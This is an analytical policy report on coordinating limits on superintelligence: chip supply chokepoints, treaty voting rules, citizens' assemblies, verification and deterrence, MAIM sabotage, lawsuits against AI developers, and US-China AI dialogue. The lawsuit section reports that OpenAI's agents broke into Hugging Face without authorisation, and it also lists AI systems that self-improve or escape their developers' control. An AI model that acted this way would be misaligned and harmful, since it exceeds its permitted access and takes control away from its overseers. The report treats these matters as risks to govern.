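The supply of AI chips passes through remarkably few countries. These were the rough shares in the mid-2020s:

| Step | Leading country | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Machines that print the finest patterns on chips | Netherlands (ASML) | 100% |
| Mirrors for those machines | Germany (Zeiss) | 100% |
| Making the most advanced processors | Taiwan (TSMC) | about 90% |
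| Fast memory that sits beside the processor | South Korea (SK Hynix, Samsung) | about 80% |
| Computing power in the 500 largest AI supercomputers | United States | about 75% |

Nearly all frontier developers are American or Chinese. The governments in the table, together with China, could control most of the production and about 90% of that computing power. Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* cites a forecast in which Europe has only 5% of the world's computing power and one frontier laboratory.

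This concentration may not last. Abu Dhabi is building a data centre campus with American partners that could eventually draw five gigawatts, and Saudi Arabia and India also plan large data centres. TSMC now makes some advanced chips in Arizona, and Huawei designs its own in China. The best open-weight models are Chinese and trail the leading models by only a few months, so even a country that has never trained a large model can get close to the frontier. Inspectors would need the consent of each new government that hosts a large cluster.

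The countries left out may also refuse the rules. The 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons let five states keep theirs. India called this discriminatory, never signed, and tested a nuclear device in 1974. Forethought admits that its list of founders is "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population", but doubts that a fairer list is feasible. A handful of states could probably control the supply of new chips for some years, but they would need many more members to monitor the chips already sold.

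### Three ways to count votes

The draft treaty for a superintelligence agency would give each state one vote in the agency's general conference. This rule gives small countries real influence, but it also lets them outvote the states that own the technology, which then stay away. In 2017, 122 countries voted for a treaty banning nuclear weapons. No nuclear-armed state took part in the talks, and none has joined since. The Law of the Sea convention passed in 1982 by 130 votes to 4. The United States voted against it because of its rules on seabed mining. Negotiators rewrote those rules in 1994 to satisfy the industrial countries, but the US Senate has still not approved the convention.

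The great-power veto kept the strongest states inside the United Nations, whereas the United States never joined the League of Nations, and Japan and Germany left it. The Security Council can act forcefully when its five permanent members agree, as they did on sanctions against North Korea's nuclear programme from 2006 to 2017. But any one of them can block action, as Russia did in 2024 when it vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored those sanctions. Scher and colleagues' agreement would have the same weakness.

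Weighted votes give more influence to members that pay more or use more of a service. At the International Monetary Fund, the United States has about 16.5% of the votes, and the most important decisions need 85%, so it can block them on its own. A 2010 reform that gave China and other growing economies more votes took effect only in 2016, after the US Congress approved it.

### How Intelsat got the United States to join

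Intelsat, the satellite organisation on which Forethought based its project, began with an even larger American share of the votes. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) traces how that share fell. Each member's votes depended on its expected use of the system, estimated from international telephone traffic. The United States started with 60.1% in 1964, helped by a rule that also counted long domestic calls to places such as Hawaii. New members together could receive at most 17% of the votes, so the American share could not fall below 50.5%.

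The allies still had some power, because fourteen kinds of important decision needed the American votes plus another 12.5%, which meant winning over at least some Europeans. If members had not agreed after 60 days, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% for matters such as budgets, contracts and launches. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5%, so the Europeans could delay these decisions but not block them. In practice, members took most decisions unanimously.

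Within a month of the 1962 law that committed it to a global satellite system, the United States had decided to leave the UN and developing countries out of the first round of talks. It feared that the Soviet Union would stall and that poorer countries would want one vote each. The founders signed interim agreements in 1964, but the United States had to promise to renegotiate them. From 1973, the permanent agreements limited it to 40% of the vote, and the American company that managed the system had to hand over that job.

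The United States decided to share control because it wanted a victory over the Soviet Union in the developing world and needed other countries to allow ground stations and reserve radio frequencies. Allied pressure had little to do with the decision. The United States had the technology and money to build the system alone, and it committed itself to an international one before consulting anybody. So a leading state may join if it keeps control of everyday decisions and the project serves a purpose it already has.

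The later loss of control was easier to accept because the choices that mattered most to Washington, such as the type of satellite, came early. Everyone also expected the American lead to shrink. Superintelligence might widen the lead instead. Under Forethought's draft treaty, members could put off the permanent arrangements until five years after AGI, or until 2045 if that came sooner. By then the country with the majority might be too powerful for anyone to hold it to the promise.

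### A vote under Forethought's rules

Forethought proposes giving 52% of the shares to the United States, 15% to the other eight founders together, 10% to countries in good standing, and 23% to later investors. Most decisions would need a simple majority. Major ones, such as releasing a model's weights or deciding whom the AI should obey, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders (six of nine).

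Suppose that the eight smaller founders have equal shares, 15% ÷ 8 ≈ 1.9% each, that all shares carry votes, and that governments have bought the whole 23%. The results would be:

| Who votes yes | Votes | Ordinary decision | Major decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States alone | 52% | Passes | Fails |
| Everyone except the United States | 48% | Fails | Fails |
| United States and all eight other founders | 67% | Passes | Passes |
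| United States and seven other founders | 65.1% | Passes | Fails |
| United States, five other founders and investors with 6% | 67.4% | Passes | Passes |
| Everyone except four of the smaller founders | 92.5% | Passes | Fails |

The United States can block any decision. Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand together hold only 7.5% of the votes, but they could stop the release of a model by opposing it, because only five founders would remain in favour. The countries outside the founding group hold 33% between them, a third of a percentage point less than they need to block a major decision, and China could be outvoted even if it bought every share on sale.

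The founders' test matters more than the percentages suggest. Forethought includes it in the main proposal but leaves it out of the draft treaty in the appendix. If companies, which get no votes, bought the whole 23%, and the project counted only voting shares, the American share would be:

52 ÷ (100 − 23) ≈ 67.5%

That is over two thirds, so without the founders' test the United States could take even major decisions alone.

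The draft's list of major decisions includes choosing the developer, deploying a model and changing the treaty, but not pausing. A supermajority would have to approve the safety policy that governs development. If a new danger fell outside that policy, though, the other eight founders could not win a vote to stop. They would have to persuade Washington or use their kill switches. Forethought would let the United States "call the shots day to day" to make the project more feasible and less bureaucratic.

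### A citizens' assembly to set the pace

All these rules count governments. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), an essay in the magazine Noema by Hélène Landemore, a political scientist at Yale, and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, instead proposes a global citizens' assembly of ordinary people. The assembly would be independent of governments and AI companies and would help set the speed of frontier development.

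Landemore and Tang start from the fact that company leaders keep racing even though they say they want to slow down. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both called for a slower pace, but American companies and officials argue against binding rules by saying that China would win. Landemore and Tang compare the problem to a stag hunt. Hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, but any one of them can leave and catch a hare alone. They would all rather have the stag, but a hunter who isn't sure the others will stay will go after a hare.

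Some invented numbers show what follows. Say that a shared slowdown is worth 10 to each of two countries, racing is worth 4 whatever the other does, and slowing down alone is worth nothing. A country that thinks its rival will slow down with probability q should slow down too if:

10q > 4, or q > 40%

Better information about the rival can therefore be enough to end the race. But suppose racing while the rival slows is worth 12, because the winner gains lasting dominance. If q is the probability that the rival slows, racing then yields 12q + 4(1 − q) = 4 + 8q on average, which is more than the 10q from slowing at every value of q. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and trust alone will not solve it, because each side does better by racing even when it is certain the other will slow.

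President Trump seems to see AI as the second kind of game. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) quotes his remark that "whoever wins AI, wins". A leader who came to believe the winner might also lose control would value winning less, which would move the game back towards a stag hunt.

To solve the stag hunt, Landemore and Tang want verification and a witness that both Washington and Beijing find credible. Evaluators who are hired by the companies and apply the companies' own thresholds cannot reassure a rival government. The assembly is meant to be more credible because its members would reflect the diversity of humanity.

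The Global Citizens' Assembly, which began work on climate and food in January 2026, already has a method for choosing such a group. A computer picks random points on a world map, using NASA data to give everyone a nearly equal chance, according to the Assembly's *The Civic Assembly*. Organisers limit the number from each country and region, and include at least 60 countries. Local partners then look for candidates near each point, and the organisers choose the final 105 members from them, as *Climate and food from a global perspective* explains. The members met online for 14 three-hour sessions over two months. DeSmog's *As the UN General Assembly Turns 80* (2026) reported plans for discussions on AI later in the year.

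A lottery for 105 seats purely proportional to population would give the United States about four members and China about 18 before any national limit. American officials might not regard that as neutral, and they might doubt that Chinese members could speak freely. The Chinese government, which claims Taiwan, might object to Tang's part in the plan.

An assembly also cannot make a state obey. Landemore conceded in August 2026 that a global AI constitution written by citizens would have the same kind of force as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. No court could enforce it, but governments that ignored it would damage their reputations and perhaps lose access to joint research or chips. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) similarly concluded from an earlier global assembly on climate that institutions do not carry out citizens' proposals without outside pressure.

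*What an AI citizens' assembly should and should not decide* suggests giving citizens a more limited job, deciding what their society values and how much risk it will accept. They can do this in two months without diagnosing a technical failure. If they decided that no project should pose more than a one-in-a-million risk of killing everyone, specialists would still have to work out whether a given training run met the standard, and governments would have to stop it if it did not.

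Landemore's August essay proposes a faster first step. AI companies would use their chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of people what AI should do and what it should never do, then produce a draft within months. People would revise the draft in online discussions, and national assemblies and a global one convened by the UN could later replace it. Landemore admits that the companies' models would be summarising public opinion about the companies, and that the models' output is often more secular or individualist than the public's views. Independent researchers would need at least the original answers to check the summaries.

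### What each plan needs from Washington and Beijing

The White House's approach requires only the United States. Scher and colleagues' halt cannot start without both the United States and China. Forethought's project needs the United States from the beginning and would invite China later, on the assumption that Washington would refuse to accept China as a founder. A UN agency could open without either country, but could do little about the largest training runs.

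It is hard to find a voting rule that would satisfy both the United States and China. If the United States held a majority of the votes, it might join, but China would have little reason to stop its own training. If each state had one vote, both countries would risk being outvoted. They could most plausibly accept a rule that gave each of them a veto, despite the risk of deadlock.

For now the American government is more openly opposed than China's. Kornbluh (2026), in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*, reports that Trump said in China that the United States opposes "anything to control" the technology. Public opinion could change this. Hendrix found that in five polls in 2026, between 55% and 77% of American adults thought AI was moving too fast or should slow down, though the questions differed and people can favour caution without voting on it. China has endorsed a UN-led body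 but has not accepted a limit on its own most capable models.

### Starting without the two leading powers

Middle powers have made rules without the strongest states before. Canada, Norway and others led the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel landmines while the United States, Russia and China stayed out. More than 160 countries joined, and many destroyed their stocks. But Finland, Poland and the Baltic states decided to leave after Russia invaded Ukraine, because they wanted mines for their own defence. Finland also helped lead the declaration on human control of AI that Aguirre welcomed in September 2026. The declaration's 22 supporters could face the same pressure if an unrestrained rival built much stronger AI.

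US allies would have more leverage over AI than they had over landmines. Forethought suggests that a group of democracies form a coalition and then bargain jointly with the United States. The Europeans did this in the Intelsat talks. They considered threatening to build a rival system, realised that they lacked the technology, and settled for the best terms they could get. Today's allies could bargain with their place in the chip supply chain.

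Using that power would be risky because ASML's machines contain American parts, and Japan and South Korea depend on the United States for their defence. Withholding new machines would also work slowly, because existing factories would keep producing chips. Forethought notes that American dependence could end once the United States had a domestic industry or owned enough chips to develop AGI. A coalition that waits for proof that AGI is close might therefore lose its best threat.

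Such a coalition could still register the chips in its member countries, train inspectors and agree on tests for models sold there. It could also draft terms for the United States and China to join later, including a veto if necessary. These steps would not directly slow a laboratory in California or Hangzhou, but they would shorten the talks if an accident persuaded either government to join.

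## Enforcement: how breaches would be detected and what would follow

A breach can be detected and still not be stopped. In 1992, IAEA inspectors found a false statement in North Korea's nuclear accounts within months of arriving, but North Korea still built a bomb. Any agreement on superintelligence therefore needs both a way to detect breaches and a response that comes early enough to stop them.

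### Ways to detect a breach

In a chip register, the factory records each AI chip it makes, sellers record who bought it, and the owner declares where it is. The number of chips made, minus those destroyed, should equal the number declared. If it doesn't, inspectors know that some are missing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* judges this more effective than searching for undeclared data centres, because few factories make the chips. Chips sold before the register began are harder to account for, since police and intelligence agencies would have to trace them buyer by buyer.

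Inspectors would then visit the declared data centres, compare serial numbers with the register, and install cameras and seals. They could also use a site's electricity consumption to check roughly how many chips it has. An H100 uses about 1.4 kilowatts, counting its share of the server and the cooling, so 10,000 of them need about 14 megawatts. If the site draws 20 megawatts, the extra 6 would be enough for about 4,300 more chips. There may be an innocent explanation, but inspectors would know to ask about the difference. They would also need the right to visit undeclared sites at short notice.

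Inspectors who know where the chips are still need to find out what they are being used for. Scher and colleagues would first check whether the chips are training a new model or running an existing one. Large training runs usually produce heavy, regular traffic between chips, which equipment inside the building can measure. Researchers have also proposed a replay test, in which the developer keeps records of a training run and an inspector repeats a short, randomly chosen stretch of it on a trusted computer. If the results match, the developer probably ran what it declared.

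Tamper-resistant parts inside the chips could eventually do much of this automatically, with fewer visits and fewer restrictions on harmless work. In June 2025, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimated that secure versions were at least two years away. Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to need continuous physical access until then.

Intelligence agencies already look for undeclared sites, using satellite images, intercepted messages, purchase records and spies. They are much better at finding a large building than at judging how capable the models inside it are. A government may also be unable to show its evidence without exposing the source, which makes it hard to convince the agreement's other members.

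Employees know what outsiders have to guess. Suppose that 200 people know about a secret project and that each has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does so is:

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

If fear cuts each person's chance of leaking to 0.1%, the total chance of a leak falls to 18%, so a large workforce does not guarantee one. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 ban on biological weapons and then employed tens of thousands of people in a secret programme to make them. Western governments learned how large it was only after one of its senior scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989.

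| Method | Readiness at the end of 2026 | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Chip register | Companies and export officials hold partial records; an international register is only a design | Chips sold earlier |
| Data-centre inspection | In use for nuclear and chemical sites; only a design for AI | Sites that nobody has declared |
| Monitoring of chip use | Cloud companies track their customers' use; Nvidia announced optional location software in 2025; tamper-resistant checks are still in development | Rivals cannot yet rely on one another's readings |
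| Intelligence | In use | Sees buildings better than abilities |
| Whistleblowers | California and the EU have legal protections and reporting channels; no international channel for AI limits exists | Countries where speaking out is dangerous |

### When the risk of getting caught is enough

Suppose that a state gains G from a breach that nobody detects and loses L if inspectors catch it and stop the project. With a chance of detection d, cheating fails to pay when:

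d × L > (1 − d) × G

which rearranges to:

d > G ÷ (G + L)

If the loss is twice the gain (L = 2G), the threshold is G ÷ 3G, or one third. If the loss is a tenth of the gain (L = 0.1G), the threshold is G ÷ 1.1G, or about 91%.

Several imperfect methods can together give a good chance of detection. If each of the five methods above had an independent 30% chance of catching a given breach, the chance that at least one would catch it would be 1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 83%. That is more than enough when L = 2G but too little when L = 0.1G. The real figure would probably be lower because the methods may fail together. For example, a site that is well hidden from satellites may also have loyal staff who are unlikely to report it.

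Superintelligence resembles the second case. A leader who expects it to bring lasting dominance will see most penalties as small by comparison. The formula is also too optimistic, because it assumes that detection always stops the project. Let e be the share of detections that come early enough to do so. A state caught too late keeps G and pays L, so the condition becomes:

d > G ÷ (eG + L)

Suppose a violator gains G from a breach and loses L if caught, and half of all detections come too late to prevent the gain. When L = 2G, the detection rate needed for deterrence rises from 33% to 40%, which is tolerable. When L = 0.1G, it rises to 167%, so even catching every breach would not deter violators.

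Because the prize is so large, an agency would achieve more by interrupting a project early than by punishing it afterwards. It would want limits set far below the danger point and standing authority to shut down a cluster within days. Punishment may not be possible once a project succeeds, since few governments would try to fine or invade a state that controlled a superintelligent system.

### Iraq, North Korea, Iran and Syria

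The IAEA inspected Iraq's main nuclear research centre, at Tuwaitha near Baghdad, about twice a year in the 1980s. Its inspectors checked the uranium that Iraq had declared and found nothing wrong, while scientists elsewhere on the site secretly worked on ways to enrich uranium for a bomb. The agency discovered the programme only in 1991, after Iraq had lost the Gulf War and had to let inspectors go almost anywhere, and the inspectors then dismantled it. In early 2003 inspectors reported no sign that Iraq had restarted it, but the United States invaded anyway, relying on intelligence that turned out to be wrong.

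In North Korea, detection worked. The government declared in 1992 that it had separated a little plutonium once, but laboratory analysis of the inspectors' samples showed that it had done so several times. North Korea refused a special inspection, and the Security Council only urged it to cooperate. A deal with the United States froze its plutonium work from 1994 until 2002, when the deal collapsed and North Korea expelled the inspectors. The UN imposed sanctions after North Korea's first nuclear test, in 2006.

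Iran hid enrichment work for about 18 years, until an opposition group exposed the plant at Natanz in 2002. Sanctions began in 2006 and helped produce a 2015 agreement that limited enrichment and gave inspectors much better access. The United States left the agreement in 2018, and Iran gradually exceeded its limits. In June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States then bombed it too. Iran suspended cooperation, and the inspectors could no longer account for roughly 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium.

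Syria joined the chemical weapons ban in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other countries helped to remove and destroy. OPCW staff kept finding gaps in the declaration. In April 2017 Syrian aircraft dropped sarin on the town of Khan Shaykhun, and within days the United States fired missiles at the base they had flown from. Investigators from the UN and the OPCW blamed the Syrian government that October. Russia blocked the renewal of their mandate, and the OPCW's members did not suspend Syria's voting rights until 2021.

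These are the famous failures, and there is no similar record of states that decided not to cheat because they feared inspectors. Even so, the delays are alarming. Inspectors checked declared material well but learned of secret sites late, through a war or a tip-off. A lag of ten or eighteen years still left time to act against a slow-moving bomb programme, but an AI project might need only months.

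The response was also unreliable. If a government expects punishment for only a quarter of detected breaches, a penalty of 2G counts as 0.5G. The chance of detection needed to deter it then doubles from one third to two thirds, even if detection always stops the project. A voting rule that lets a violator's ally block the response has the same effect as a smaller penalty.

### From fines to force

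| Response | Who can use it | Speed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine | Regulators and courts | Months or years | Limited by what the company can pay |
| Court order | Judges | Days in an emergency, otherwise years | Binds only those within the court's reach |
| Loss of chips | Countries in the supply chain | Immediate for new chips | Installed chips keep working |
| Sanctions | Governments | Months or years | Other countries may keep trading |
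| Sabotage | States with strong cyber forces or spies | Hours, after long preparation | Usually only delays the project |
| Force | Military powers | Hours or days | Could start a war |

At the maximum of $10 million a day, fines under the FRONTIER Act would reach $1 billion after 100 days, which a company expecting to dominate the world economy might gladly pay. The Act's prison terms for wilful offenders would probably be a stronger deterrent, because executives cannot pass them on to shareholders.

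Withholding chips hurts a country that is still building its data centres but does little against one that already has enough chips. A cluster of 100,000 chips could finish a very large training run within weeks, long before a halt in deliveries had any effect. An agreement would need a way to switch off or seal the chips already in place.

Sanctions deter better if the other side knows about them beforehand. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, identifies a significant gap in American strategy on this point and suggests that the United States commit to specific responses, such as economic sanctions, if a foreign state steals model weights or attacks AI infrastructure. Officials would have a detailed classified plan and a vaguer public one. The same approach could apply to breaches of a training limit.

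Military force has a mixed record against weapons programmes. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and Iraq then secretly put far more people to work on enrichment. Israel destroyed a Syrian reactor in 2007, and Syria never rebuilt it. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* cites Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2023 statement that countries enforcing a moratorium should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre from the air. That threat is more believable against a small state than against one with nuclear weapons.

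### The Public Citizen lawsuit

In the United States, campaigners have sought a halt through the courts without waiting for a treaty or a new law. On 12 November 2026, the consumer group Public Citizen and three other non-profits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, asking the court to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*).

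The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices and lets a judge order a company to stop. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists the five practices that the groups call unlawful:

- having AI systems improve themselves
- developing AGI or superintelligence
- deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks
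- deploying systems that hack other people's computers
- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control

The groups also argue that the companies' conduct is a public nuisance, an old legal category for harm to a community's health or comfort.

Private plaintiffs can sue under this law only if they themselves have lost money or property. Swenson reports that the non-profits say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the dangers of AI. California's highest court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, so the claim is plausible.

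Much of the evidence comes from the companies' own statements. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". It also cites a document that Anthropic filed two days earlier for its planned share offering, in which the company warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. If that is right, damages cannot deter properly either, because a company can lose no more than it owns, however much harm it does.

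The complaint also describes how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. Nobody at OpenAI had decided to break in, so the threat of a penalty could have helped prevent it only by making managers spend more on monitoring.

The plaintiffs have a good case that break-ins are unlawful. They will find it much harder to show that training a model is unlawful before it has hurt anyone, since no statute bans superintelligence. Lawyers in Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* urge caution about suing to prevent a disaster that hasn't happened. Even Anthropic's draft bill, with its demanding test of foreseeable and imminent danger, would give a court a clearer rule than these plaintiffs have. A judge who agreed with them would also have to decide which models count as frontier models and when the companies could start again.

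States have filed narrower requests. Florida sued OpenAI in June and in September asked a court to order the company to stop developing new models (Walker and Lotz, 2026, *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*). The order would allow new models with independent guardrails, according to *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026). In October, eight other states asked for an order barring OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it could ensure that they were aligned with human values. By mid-November, Florida's request was still pending, and reportedly no court had ruled on the non-profits' suit.

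After Florida's filing, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). The lawsuit may have influenced the pause, though the timing alone doesn't prove it. OpenAI also wanted any rules to apply to the entire industry. OpenAI has a point, because an order against one developer mostly helps its competitors, and an order against all five American defendants would leave Chinese developers free to continue.

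### Mutual assured AI malfunction

No court can halt a foreign government's project, but a rival government might sabotage it. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, now at Meta, built a theory of deterrence on this possibility in 2025. They called it mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A state that alone had superintelligence could develop new weapons so fast that even nuclear-armed rivals would be at its mercy. It might also lose control of the system, which would endanger its allies too.
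2. Rivals would not trust a promise to use superintelligence peacefully, so they would want to stop the project before it succeeded.
3. They probably could. Frontier AI needs huge, hot data centres that are hard to put underground, security at most laboratories is lax, and the chip supply chain is fragile.
4. A government that expects sabotage has a reason to hold back, or to accept inspections that show it is not making a bid for dominance.

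The sabotage would escalate from covert interference through open cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) write in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that it would clearly be justified against a large fleet of AI systems designing the next generation without people. They compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. Unlike nuclear deterrence, MAIM doesn't depend on retaliation, so it can work even if the victim never finds out who did the damage.

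Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, make the most damaging reply, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote. A state that halts its project to avoid sabotage loses essentially what it would lose through sabotage, the project itself. L in the deterrence condition is then close to zero, so the chance of successful interruption would have to be close to 100% to give the state a reason to stop rather than continue and hope to avoid interruption.

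Interruption is nowhere near that certain. *Refining MAIM*, by David Abecassis, points out that developers can restart training from the last good copy of a model. Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's enrichment plant, probably hit only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have damaged. In the war games Abecassis has seen, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects, and both kept going, only more slowly. To threaten more than delay, a state would have to attack things other than the AI project, which makes war more likely.

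The attacker also risks retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney note in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that a 2018 American policy document left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. If developers protect their projects well against hackers and spies, only the threat of missiles remains. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) call this dangerously unstable in *Against racing to AGI*.

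*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, published by AI Frontiers, argues that rivals may not know when to act. AI research is automated gradually, so there is no single day when a state crosses a line. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang hope that threats will persuade states to open their projects to inspection, but MIRI objects that a state needs something like inspection to know when its threat should apply. Mistakes could be dangerous. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) warn that even an unjustified fear of a first strike can make governments quick to attack in a crisis.

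Hendrycks and Khoja answer that these dangers come from racing and would exist without MAIM. They say that in most projections automated research takes months or years to produce superintelligence, which is long enough to intervene. They also argue that a vague red line can still deter rivals, since none has tested how the United States would respond to a cyberattack that took down its power grid. A state that kept racing would have to spend money on protection and might avoid the riskiest methods.

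This is a fair defence of MAIM as a way to gain some time, which is mostly what its proponents want from it, but MAIM looks weak as a way to prevent superintelligence. Their comparison with the 2025 strikes on Iran is discouraging, because the strikes damaged Iran's nuclear facilities but left inspectors knowing less, and Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. Abecassis would set limits much earlier, at chip factories and large concentrations of computing power, where foreign governments can see a breach and still have time to act. Sabotage would then be a last resort if a chip agreement failed.

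Two of the RAND critiques would instead reduce what a country gains by winning the race. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter whatever military abilities a rival's AI provides. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurances. Winning is worth less if the other side can survive losing. If the gain from a breach fell from ten times the loss from being caught to the same size as that loss, the chance of detection needed to deter a breach would fall from 91% to 50%. Resilience against a rival would help much less if the system escaped its owner's control, because negotiating with the owner could no longer stop it.

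## Information sharing: what would be disclosed, to whom and at what risk

Inspectors and regulators depend on developers for most of the information they need. Some of that information would also help a competitor build a stronger model or a thief steal one, so a coordinating body needs different rules for different kinds of information.

### Six kinds of information

| Information | Who needs it | What a rival or thief could do with it |
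|---|---|---|
| Incident alerts | The victim at once, then other developers and governments | Exploit a security hole that nobody has closed yet |
| Test methods | Evaluators and regulators everywhere | Train a model to pass the test without making it safer |
| Test results | Regulators and, under a treaty, inspectors | See how far ahead a competitor is and which model is worth stealing |
| Safety techniques | Every developer of powerful models | Build more useful models, or look for ways around the safeguards |
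| Chip locations | Inspectors and treaty partners | Choose targets for sabotage or bombing |
| Model weights | The developer, and evaluators working on its computers | Run the model, strip out its safeguards and train it further |

Incident alerts are the easiest to share, because a useful warning can be short. If an AI agent has broken into a hospital's computers, the hospital needs to know when it happened, which machine the agent entered and how to fix the security flaw, but not how the developer trained the model. The details are dangerous only until the flaw is fixed, so security researchers usually tell the system's owner first and often wait about 90 days before publishing.

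Sharing a test's general method is fairly harmless, and national institutes already run joint tests. The exact questions need more protection because a developer could train its model on them, and questions about pathogens could show a terrorist what to look for. Results are also commercially sensitive, as Anthropic's redactions in METR's study showed. A foreign government might have to accept being told only whether a model passed.

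A register of data centres would help attackers as well as inspectors. It would reveal little about where large data centres are, because they are already visible to satellites. The same was true of the missile bases whose locations the United States and Russia shared with each other under the New START treaty. A register would reveal more about small or military sites, and about how many chips each building holds.

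Developers do not need to hand over model weights for safety testing, because outsiders can test a model on the developer's own computers. Theft is already a source of tension. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote a memo accusing Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI from American companies.

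### The US-China dialogue

When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman confirmed this a few days later but gave no date or agenda, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that the two governments had announced few further details by July. It quotes Jeannette Chu, a former American export control official in Beijing, who argued that the United States should keep talking because doing so shows it where China is succeeding and failing. China can learn the same things about the United States, so both sides have a reason to disclose little.

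The first proper exchange took place in September, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York. According to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026), Bessent proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security. Trump sounded much less interested. On 24 September, just before meeting Xi in Washington, he wrote that he wanted to leave "super intelligence" exactly where it was, and added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ [Department of Justice]!" Hours later Xi, standing beside him, said that AI must always remain under human control.

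The White House published the results of the summit late on 25 September, and China's State Council published its version the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts, which match almost word for word. Both include a dialogue on risks and benefits and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. But the White House wrote that the two countries had "established" a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" that would next meet "by November 2026", while the State Council wrote that they had agreed to establish an "AI Dialogue", with the next exchange "in November 2026".

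*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House also said both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". China's text doesn't use the term. This difference is harmless while "SI" means all AI in American law, but if Congress adopted a narrower definition, the American version of the channel would cover fewer incidents than the Chinese one.

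Neither government has defined an incident, and Berkowitz notes that it is also unclear what each would tell the other. Kratsios wrote that "international dialogue cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026). The two countries separately agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

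In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two governments to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The September texts mention only an exchange of views.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed on "minimum guardrails", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump said they had discussed superintelligence without defining it. Washington had tightened its limits on AI chip exports to China shortly before the meeting. The day after the meeting, Bessent said there was an understanding that humans would always take part in military decisions that use AI. Voice of America reported in November 2026 that no written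 statement after the talks included this understanding. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how it would work.

| Commitment | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| A regular dialogue on AI | Both governments' written texts, September |
| A channel for incidents | Both governments' written texts, September |
| Exchange of testing practices | Bessent's speech, 10 November |
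| "Minimum guardrails" | News reports of the Shenzhen meeting, 19 November |
| Humans involved in military decisions | Bessent's television interview, 20 November |

The incident channel has the firmest basis of anything the two countries have agreed about AI, but they have not settled its design.

### What a working alert channel needs

Berkowitz reports that some have compared the channel to the Cold War's "red telephone", which was actually a teleprinter link. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, it could take half a day to deliver, decode and translate an important message between Washington and Moscow. The two governments agreed on a direct line the following June. Each side wrote in its own language so that the other received its exact words, and operators tested the line every hour.

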